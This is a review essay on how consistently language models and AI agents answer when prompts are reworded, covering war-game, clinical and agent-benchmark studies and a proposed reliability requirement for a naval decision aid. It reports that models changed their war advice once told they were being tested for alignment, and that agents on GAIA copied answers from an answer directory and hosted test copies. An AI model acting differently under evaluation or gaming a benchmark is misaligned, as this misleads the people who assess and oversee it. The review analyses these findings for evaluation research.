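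Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found much more stability outside the military field. Six models repeatedly judged the risk in three kinds of situation (steering a drone, prioritising patients and investing money) and then chose one of several actions. For a given level of perceived risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its usual action 99.7 per cent of the time on average, and Grok 4 did so 80.3 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that models can keep a steady attitude to risk when the task is narrow. However, the measure leaves out variation in perceived risk, which an operator would also be exposed to. Qwen3-Max always chose the same action for a given level of perceived risk in the drone task, but its risk ratings for identical conditions had a standard deviation of about half their average.

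Translation is a more demanding test of wording, because it should preserve the facts while changing every word. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nation was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of 30 English runs and none of 30 Japanese runs. With the English prompt, telling the model to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent.

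Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language and situation. This choice was consistent and also correct under the rules of the game, since launching guaranteed victory without risk. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians, so these rates are a poor guide to what the models would advise a real government. The large effect of language on Claude is more informative, because the game was the same in both languages.

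A single extra sentence can also change which facts most influence a model's answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war under 32 combinations of facts, ten times each. Adding "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, and the score fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06, so with the added sentence it gave almost the same answer whether the facts favoured war or not. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. This is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the sentence adds the information that the model is being tested, though nothing about the war. But a test whose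 prompt states its purpose may produce different advice from what operators will get.

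## The same patient described in different words

Clinical questions often have a right answer, and a changed answer can lead to the wrong treatment. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) presents one patient's case and two rewordings of it. The patient is a 72-year-old man with a long history of smoking and a productive cough. He is short of breath, wheezing and bringing up more sputum than usual, and he has a barrel chest. The prompt lists four diagnoses and asks for an answer and an explanation in a fixed, machine-readable format.

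| Version of the note | Diagnosis | Format followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | COPD | Yes |
| Medical terms replaced | COPD | No |
| Sentences restructured | Pulmonary oedema | No |

The right answer is COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), a lasting narrowing of the airways that is common in smokers. The third answer, pulmonary oedema, is fluid in the lungs, often due to a failing heart. Doctors treat a flare-up of COPD mainly with drugs that open the airways and oedema mainly with drugs that remove fluid, so the third answer points to the wrong treatment. The second answer is faulty in a less obvious way, because its explanation refers to the patient's "known history of COPD" when the original note records only smoking and a cough.

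This example is only an illustration, because Alkaeed prints the answers without the reworded notes and does not name the model or say whether it gave the same answer when asked again. The wider test covered GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine, on 100 medical exam questions. The "response rate" fell from 98 or 99 per cent on the original questions to about 96 per cent with replaced terms and 93 to 95 per cent with restructured sentences. Alkaeed defines this rate as the share of valid responses but later calls it accuracy. Models this old are very unlikely to have got 99 per cent of such questions right, so the figures probably show a small loss of usable answers and provide little evidence about diagnoses.

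The rewordings may also have changed the facts. Alkaeed's program chose replacements by comparing numerical representations of words, and one example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the chest) with "stethoscope". Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss a negation, a change in timing or a different stage of disease. The model could therefore have answered pulmonary oedema because the facts in the note had changed.

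### Rewordings that keep the facts

Some changes to the smoker's note should make no difference, such as replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnoea" or mentioning the wheeze before the smoking history instead of after it. Other changes alter the clinical meaning. Breathlessness that began before the cough would suggest different causes, "possible wheeze" is weaker evidence than "wheeze", and "slightly more sputum" describes a milder case than "much more sputum".

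Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, took far more care to preserve meaning. They took 100 questions from each of two medical test sets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They instructed it not to change numbers, doses, severity, timing, negation or the side of the body affected. Three smaller models then checked whether the original and the rewording each implied the other, and a rewording passed if at least two models found that they did. After a further review by two language models and one clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

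The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the five options, without sampling, so run-to-run variation should have had almost no effect. Depending on the model and test set, 7 to 17 per cent of rewordings changed the answer. For 15 to 37 per cent of questions, the model was right on at least one version and wrong on another. Putting the question differently and switching to everyday language generally caused the most changes, while abbreviations and passive sentences caused fewer.

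Medical training did not consistently help, and models with few flips were not necessarily accurate. On MedQA, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate model (72 per cent) but also had flips on the most questions (37 per cent). Qwen2.5-1.5B had flips on the fewest (15 per cent), but it got only 29 per cent of the original questions right (guessing among five options would give 20 per cent), so it had few correct answers to lose. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that Gemma 2 was the most consistent model in its tests and the least accurate.

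Compressing a model to four bits also changed the share of questions with a flip, which rose from 12 to 20 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on DiagnosisQA but fell from 25 to 18 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA.

### Emphasis and uncertainty

Tone is harder to classify than vocabulary because a patient's alarm or hesitation can be a clinical clue. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used physicians' responses to judge whether tone should matter. In one case, a 28-year-old whose arms sometimes ache after a sneeze asks, "Should I be worried?!" The uncertain version ends "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" and the emphatic version says that the arms "really" sometimes hurt. Other versions swapped or removed the patient's gender in cases that mentioned no sex-specific conditions.

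Ten physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone, or needed a test or referral. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority view on the original version counted as correct.

The physicians also responded to tone. On tests and referrals, they were correct 92.1 per cent of the time on original cases and 84.5 per cent of the time on emphatic ones. The mix of cases may explain part of this gap, since the emphatic versions came from only two of the four datasets. Still, responding to emphasis is not obviously a fault in a model if doctors do it too.

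Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the tone and gender changes.

| Physicians or model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

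This is good evidence that some models change their recommendations when doctors do not. It cannot show that doctors are more consistent in general, because the researchers selected the cases on which the doctors had been consistent. The models are also dated.

A leading question is a clearer case of wording that should not change the answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) describes a test of eight models using 6,614 pairs of positively and negatively framed questions, with the same clinical trial evidence supplied for both questions in a pair. The framing influenced what the models reported about the evidence. A hopeful patient and a doubtful one could therefore get different accounts of the same trial.

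### Four ways to ask about one X-ray

The wording of the request can also vary while the patient's record stays the same. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested eight models that accept both images and text. The models classified 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, as normal or abnormal. The request came in four formats: a plain question, instructions to an assistant, a formal radiology request and a checklist.

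The researchers measured agreement between formats with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for chance agreement in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. If a model says yes and no equally often, two formats agree by chance half the time, and the kappa converts as follows:

share of X-rays on which two formats agree = (1 + kappa) / 2

A kappa of 0.95 then means agreement on about 97 per cent of X-rays, 0.75 means 88 per cent and 0.24 means 62 per cent. The table gives the kappas for seven of the models in two experiments. One examined conflicts between the image and the report, and the other added irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray. The two experiments used slightly different prompts.

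| Model | Image and report | Irrelevant history added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The two frontier models were much steadier than most of the open models. GPT-5 ran at its default temperature, so some of its remaining variation may be run-to-run noise. Model size does not fully explain the difference, because Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, was the steadiest model in the first experiment by a small margin.

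Consistent answers across formats are also weak evidence that a model reads the X-ray, because a model that takes its answer from the written report can easily give the same answer in all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 83 per cent of the time, whether they had the image and the report or the report alone. When the researchers substituted a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18 per cent for GPT-5 and 17 per cent for Gemini.

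### Whether better models remove the problem

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. Xia took 400 real cases from a hospital in Shanghai and had each rewritten in six styles: neutral, very polite, anxious, dialectal, poorly educated and medically knowledgeable. Every version kept the same facts, including when the illness began and which symptoms were absent. Eight models diagnosed each version three times at temperature zero, in Chinese and in English. The table gives the accuracy of the five strongest models on the Chinese notes and how often they repeated their diagnoses.

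| Model | Accuracy, worst to best style | Same leading diagnosis in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 95.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 79.8% |

One small model with 4 billion parameters gave the same leading diagnosis in all three runs on only 27 per cent of cases, and another of the same size did so on only 18 per cent.

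Average accuracy can hide changes in individual diagnoses that cancel out, but Xia also compared Gemini's diagnoses case by case. The text of the diagnosis differed between the neutral and low-education styles in 22 of 400 cases (5.5 per cent), and every difference was in the detail. Run-to-run variation could account for nearly all of these differences. Gemini's three runs disagreed in 8 per cent of cases, and if one run usually differed from the other two, any two runs would disagree in about 5.3 per cent.

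Xia's other main measure, which the paper calls semantic similarity, is weaker evidence. It counts the pairs of characters (or, in English, the words) that two answers share, so adding a "not" would barely change the score. Xia also limits the conclusion to common conditions with typical symptoms and complete records. When accuracy is near 98 per cent, few cases are borderline enough for different wording to change the answer. Xia points out that in a conversation, a patient's manner can change what the system asks next, and therefore which facts it collects.

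Results on other tasks are less reassuring. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports tests of four systems that answer questions about microscope slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on average accuracy but changed 8 to 23 per cent of answers. In *PSF-Med* (2026), GPT-5-mini changed 19 per cent of its answers about medical images after paraphrasing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 23 per cent. Both rates come from 500 questions chosen because many models had answered them inconsistently, so they are closer to a worst case than to an average.

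*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, the kind a hospital can run on its own computers. Retelling exam cases in a patient's voice lowered accuracy by about ten points, and the drop was not detectably smaller for larger models. Restating the patient's account as a clinical case before the model answered halved the drop.

Training on varied wording may help a model handle reworded notes more than greater size does. *RetiJev* (2026) compares two versions of an eye-care model with 0.8 billion parameters, one trained on standard notes and the other also trained on one paraphrase of each note. On notes paraphrased by a language model not used in training, the first version was right 78.1 per cent of the time and the second 97.4 per cent. A general model with 27 billion parameters and no training on the task scored 83.3 per cent. The task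 was narrow, but comparing the two small versions isolates the effect of the paraphrases well.

The leading models therefore now seem largely unaffected by differences in how patients express themselves, at least when the case is common and the record is complete. There is much less evidence on how they handle unusual cases or long conversations. Many of the smaller models that hospitals can run themselves are still sensitive to wording.

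### How consistent clinicians are

Doctors are inconsistent too, so an aid should not be expected to be perfectly stable. *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays of children* reports reader agreement on a task similar to that of Restrepo and colleagues. Three readers agreed with their own earlier readings on 84 to 95.5 per cent of X-rays, with kappas from 0.51 to 0.86. Kappas between readers were about 0.59.

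In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists twice classified 65 lung CT scans as normal or abnormal. Each changed their verdict on 11 to 21 of the scans, or 17 to 32 per cent. The study's kappas for these repeat readings, 0.48 to 0.83, need some caution because they are higher than the counts allow for a simple two-way choice. Agreement between hospitals can be worse. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* reports an overall kappa of 0.44 for a standard scale used in lung cancer screening.

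By these figures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about as consistent across request formats as human readers are across repeat readings, or more so, while Janus-Pro and LLaVA were much less consistent. The comparison is rough because the images differed and the models had written reports to follow. The human variation also came from reading the same image on another occasion, while the models' variation came from rewording the request.

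Clinicians also vary on written cases. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 case descriptions into three classes of heart risk and agreed only moderately. Five of the 11 models matched or beat the clinicians' combined score. However, several model outputs were wrong by two classes, an error no clinician made. Confusing the lowest risk with the highest is much more serious than missing by one class, but a tally of disagreements would count both errors equally.

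*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) found more variation among doctors than in models. The study compared 137 doctors from an earlier survey with seven models, each playing 137 invented doctors. The doctors and models rated how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening and dietary advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. For short visits, the standard deviation of the ratings was typically about 1.3 to 1.4 among the doctors and 0.5 to 0.6 for the models. The models' smaller spread is unsurprising, because each model was a single system playing all 137 roles.

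### Whether a model is a second opinion

Variation between doctors is useful because a second doctor may catch the first one's mistake, provided that the two do not tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an aid each choose between two diagnoses, and each is wrong on 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, the aid disagrees with the doctor on nine-tenths of the doctor's errors, and when the two agree they are right 98.8 per cent of the time (0.81 divided by 0.82). If half of the aid's errors fall on cases that the doctor also gets wrong, the aid disagrees with the doctor on only half of the doctor's errors, and when the two agree they are right 94.4 per cent of the time (0.85 divided by 0.90), although the aid's reliability figure is still 90 per cent.

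The results from Avnat and colleagues suggest that models and doctors make overlapping errors. The models ranked services much as the doctors did, with an average correlation of 0.83. Doctors are known to give too little priority to advice on diet, exercise and weight, and the models gave it even less. For short visits, 38 per cent of doctors rated these services as likely to come up, compared with 8.8 per cent of the models' invented doctors. A doctor who neglects dietary advice would therefore probably get little correction from such a model. When the researchers asked the models to revise the doctors' average ratings, the typical revision slightly increased the years of life gained per recommended service for long visits, but not for short ones.

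Asking the same model again is an even weaker second opinion. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 dilemmas in which two recommendations were both medically reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. On 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of physicians chose the same option, so a patient who consulted a second doctor would often have heard a different view. The typical model, however, gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82 per cent of the dilemmas. A model's variation between runs on a dilemma was almost uncorrelated with the physicians' disagreement about it (−0.005 on average), so a doctor cannot take a model's consistent answer as a sign that colleagues would agree.

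## Princeton's reliability profile for AI agents

Most of the studies described so far used their own measures, so their results are hard to combine. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a common set of measures for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. They replace the single success rate with twelve scores in four groups. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

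| Group | Score | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure when the agent repeats a task |
| | Action types | How often each kind of action occurs in each run |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with and without simulated tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy with and without changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
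| | Prompt | Accuracy on paraphrased and original instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes against confidence on failures |
| | Brier score | Stated confidence against the outcome of each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were |

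The four groups come from engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Rabanser and colleagues treat them as separate from accuracy because agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, as Aid A in the first section does, an organisation can give those tasks to people. It cannot do this if the agent fails on different tasks from run to run. Accuracy also doesn't measure severity, since a misnamed folder and a permanently deleted document each count as one failure.

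The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average could hide rare but severe failures. They calculate it as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an example from a customer-service test. GPT-5.2 broke a rule on about 5 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625, so its safety score was 0.97. Including that score would have raised its overall reliability from 0.81 to 0.85, even though its violations were on average worse than medium.

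### Success on one run and on every run

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a given task. Then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Aid A scores 1 because it always succeeds or always fails on any given case. Aid B, which is right 80 per cent of the time on every case, scores 0.6², or 0.36. The score also equals twice the probability that two independent runs have the same outcome, minus one. Aid B's runs agree 68 per cent of the time, which again gives 0.36.

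Researchers who test agents often report two other figures, known as pass@k and pass^k. For a task with success rate p and k independent runs, they are

success on at least one run = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success on every run = pᵏ

Averaged over tasks, Aid A scores 80 per cent on both measures, however many runs there are. With five runs, Aid B scores 99.97 per cent for success on at least one run and 33 per cent for success on every run. Success on at least one run is a sensible measure for a coding agent if automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but it is of little use to someone taking advice, who has no such test. Success on every run matters more to an organisation that will face the same case many times or has several people asking about it.

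The published formula for outcome consistency corrects an earlier one in Princeton University's *Methodology*. The earlier formula divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate, but used a version of the variance that is slightly larger than p(1 − p). With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the score, which is one minus the ratio, was −0.25, and the software raised it to zero. A task with four successes in five therefore scored the same as one with three. Four readers pointed out the mistake. The corrected formula in effect divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest value it can take for any success rate.

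The old scores are still informative because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, which appears to use the old formula, gives values from 0.52 to 0.72 for 12 agents. On the remaining 28 to 48 per cent of tasks, the agent succeeded at least once and failed at least once. That share also equals the difference between the percentage of tasks the agent completed in at least one of the five runs and the percentage it completed in all five.

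### Fifteen models and two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test was GAIA, 165 questions that each have one short correct answer and require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

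Each agent did every task five times with the same prompt. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate runs, the researchers simulated tool failures and changed the format of dates, field names and other data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

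The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. They left the models they classified as reasoning models, six of the 15, at the provider's default because those models have no temperature setting. Reasoning models may therefore have had sampling noise that the older models did not, which makes it harder to tell whether consistency has improved over time. Rabanser and colleagues caution instead that a temperature of zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher one to reach their best accuracy.

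The paraphrases were not always equally difficult. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. The software discarded very short paraphrases, but the study doesn't describe any check on meaning like those Faghih and colleagues made.

Agents could also cheat on GAIA at first. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, they had access to a directory containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. The team blocked access to both for the final version, because an agent that looks up the answer every time would appear accurate and consistent.

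### Accuracy has improved faster than consistency

The table gives results for three of the models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark*, and the τ-bench figures come from pages on individual models, such as Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The figures marked "about" are calculated from GPT-5.5's GAIA scores and its averages over both tests.

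| Model and test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
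| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | about 0.82 | about 0.90 | about 0.72 | about 0.99 |

GPT-5.5 got nearly twice as many GAIA questions right as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was almost the same. With 165 tasks, the standard error of a consistency score could be as much as 0.04, so 0.58 and 0.60 are indistinguishable. On the 26 τ-bench tasks, differences of less than about 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

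Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for action types and 0.53 for order. Its resource score was 0.61, so the cost and duration of a task were also hard to predict.

Calibration has improved much more clearly. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's average confidence and its actual success rate, across tasks grouped by stated confidence. On GAIA the average gap was 62 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 12 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination is the probability that an agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench but slightly lower on GAIA, so it is evidently harder for agents to tell which answers are wrong than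 to estimate their overall success rate.

Wording mattered more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The score is

prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original prompts, or 1 if the ratio is higher

GPT-5.2's score of 0.73 on GAIA means its accuracy fell from 33 per cent to about 24 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search, while an airline request allows few valid actions however the customer phrases it.

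They contrast this with tool failures, which most models seemed to handle well, but the failure test was mild. The software simulated a fault on 20 per cent of tool calls and then, according to the published code outline, tried up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The fault reached the agent only if all three attempts failed, which happened on about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The high scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents cope better with broken tools than with new wording.

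### A model that always fails

An agent that failed every task would have a perfect outcome consistency of 1. If it also reported zero confidence each time, its Brier score would be perfect too. Its prompt robustness would be undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. No real agent failed every task, but Claude 3 Haiku was right on only 12.9 per cent of GAIA runs and still tied with three of the most accurate agents for the highest outcome consistency.

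The score is therefore not independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent. For an agent with overall accuracy a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², the value it would have if every task had the same success rate. That minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. A simple adjustment is to ask how far the score has risen from its minimum towards 1:

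adjusted consistency = (outcome consistency − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

This equals the share of the variation in outcomes due to differences between tasks. It is 1 for Aid A and 0 for Aid B, and an agent that always fails gets no score.

On this measure, Claude 3 Haiku drops from joint first on GAIA to eleventh of 15, with a score of 0.64. The four most accurate agents score between 0.76 and 0.81. GPT-5.5 scores only 0.57, so its inconsistency is not an artefact of the formula. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of the explanation may be that weak models fail the same tasks every time, a possibility the researchers mention when discussing GAIA's harder questions.

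Five runs also give only a rough estimate of p. A task can score only 1 (all five runs alike), 0.36 (a four-to-one split) or 0.04 (three to two). An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because chance sometimes makes the runs agree. If runs are independent, the expected score is

expected score with five runs = 0.2 + 0.8 × true score

so Aid B would average 0.49 instead of 0.36. By the same formula, GPT-5.5's 0.60 on GAIA corresponds to a true score of about 0.50. Even without this correction, a score of 0.60 is possible only if the agent had mixed results on at least two-fifths of the tasks.

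Outcome consistency also does not measure whether the answers themselves agree. A New York City chatbot for business owners gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question, one of the failures that motivated the study. That question would have scored 1 because all ten answers were failures, although Rabanser and colleagues state that low outcome consistency would have revealed the problem. To detect it, a tester would have to compare the answers with each other as well as with the correct one.

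Prompt robustness has a similar weakness, because it compares only averages. GPT-4o's results on MATH-500, where seven questions flipped each way, would give a ratio of exactly 1. The cap at 1 adds a small downward bias, since chance can lower the score but can't raise it above 1. A very inaccurate agent can also score well because its accuracy has little room to fall. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect prompt robustness on τ-bench means only that its accuracy was no lower than 20.5 per cent on the paraphrases.

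The experiment already includes five paraphrases and five unchanged runs of every task, so the researchers could get a better measure by counting the tasks with mixed results in each set. The difference between the two counts would show how much instability rewording adds to the variation between unchanged runs.

The Brier score needs a baseline as well. It is

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

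with confidence between 0 and 1, and an outcome of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reported 50 per cent confidence would score 0.75 whatever happened. On GAIA, ten of the 15 agents scored less than that.

The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Averaged over both tests, the agents' accuracy ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. But an uninformative answer scores 0.75 on the predictability part of overall reliability, and two of the three robustness scores are close to 1 for most models. The overall score therefore can't vary much, and its slope cannot be compared directly with that of accuracy. The score also depends on the test. Princeton University's *Agent* gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. Individual scores, such as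 GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA, are much better evidence of a problem than the overall trend.

### Would better models make the measures redundant?

Two models with equal accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable and in how much small changes to the input degrade their performance. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to always be right would also be perfectly consistent, but they note that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests.

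The minimum possible outcome consistency rises with accuracy, from 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy to 0.64 at 90 per cent, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Consistency is therefore worth measuring separately for an aid that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent it can vary very little. GPT-6.2 Astra is already near 99 per cent accuracy on the common, fully described diagnoses that Xia tested.

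The reply about harder tests is less convincing for a decision aid. Test designers raise the difficulty as models improve, but an aid's job may stay the same for years, and a better model could eventually do it almost perfectly. Severity is worth measuring either way, because even if an aid is wrong only once in 100 cases, that error could waste ten minutes or kill a patient.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability is not always desirable. Consistency is a drawback in a brainstorming tool, for example, so they suggest that users weight each score to suit their purpose, or leave it out. This is reasonable, and it would apply to a planning staff that wants several different courses of action. But it means that no single ranking of agents by reliability can suit everyone.

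### From agents to advice

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish automation, where the agent's output takes effect directly, from augmentation, where a person reviews it first. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Decision aids are a form of augmentation, so by this argument they need less reliability than autonomous systems.

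That is true only if the person can catch the errors. In the hotel-review experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues included, people who could overrule the system were slightly less accurate than the system alone.

The predictability scores may matter more for advice than for autonomous agents, because a person with limited time has to decide which recommendations to check. Good discrimination would let them check the least confident ones first. With GPT-5.2's score of 0.57 on τ-bench, checking in that order would be little better than choosing at random. The stated confidence may also change from run to run. The Princeton software measures this variation but leaves it out of the consistency score, which is sensible for an unattended agent but less so for an aid whose user sees the confidence.

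Other scores need adapting. For an aid that searches documents before it answers, action consistency becomes a measure of whether it consults the same documents each time. Safety has to mean the harm that would result if the person followed the advice, since the aid does nothing itself. Outcome consistency applies only to recommendations that someone can mark right or wrong, which excludes much of the advice in the Taiwan Strait simulation.

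Rabanser and colleagues do not claim to measure reliability in the engineering sense of performance over time. That would require a definition of failure, a stated range of conditions and an operational profile, which describes the cases a system will meet and their frequency. They argue that none of these is settled for general agents, which may encounter any web page or instruction. These requirements are easier to meet for a decision aid with one job, because its owner can at least list the kinds of question it is for.

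In their September 2026 review, Pan and colleagues are more confident that established reliability methods can be adapted to AI. They would also define failure more broadly than the Princeton outcome scores do, so that it includes a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning. Under their definition, an aid succeeds if it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person, although GAIA would mark that referral wrong.

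Counting referrals as successes makes sense for advice, but an aid could then achieve perfect reliability by referring every case, so a tester would also have to report how many cases the aid answered. Judging the reasoning is harder because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Their example of a maintenance assistant shows why testing the model alone is not enough. The assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, but the technician does the wrong thing. Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together.

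Pan and colleagues also say that a test result supports a claim only about the exact configuration tested. If the prompt, model, tools, policy or workflow changes, they require the owner to record the change and retest whatever it affects. The owner of a hosted aid can follow this rule only if the provider announces its changes.

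## Writing and testing a reliability requirement for a military aid

Suppose a navy wants an aid for the officers who watch for threats to a ship. The aid reads incoming reports about a contact (an aircraft or vessel that sensors have detected but nobody has identified) and labels it hostile or not hostile. The officer sees the label and decides what to do. The aid and all its figures are invented. Unlike the advice in the Taiwan Strait simulation, its labels can be checked as right or wrong, at least for contacts whose identity later became known.

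### What the requirement has to fix

The requirement "the aid shall be at least 75 per cent reliable" would not be testable on its own. The table lists what else it would need to specify.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One model version, with its instructions, temperature, reference documents, serving software and hardware |
| Cases | The mix of contacts met on last year's patrols, one in five of them hostile and a quarter with incomplete reports |
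| Wordings | 60% full questions, 30% abbreviated questions, 10% leading questions |
| Errors | A wrong label, or no label within 30 seconds |
| Bar | At least 75% right on average, shown with a 95% margin of error |

The configuration covers anything that could change an answer, including the serving software, which can change results even when the model stays the same. If the aid queries the model three times and shows the majority label, the vote is part of the configuration, and one test run consists of all three queries and produces one majority label.

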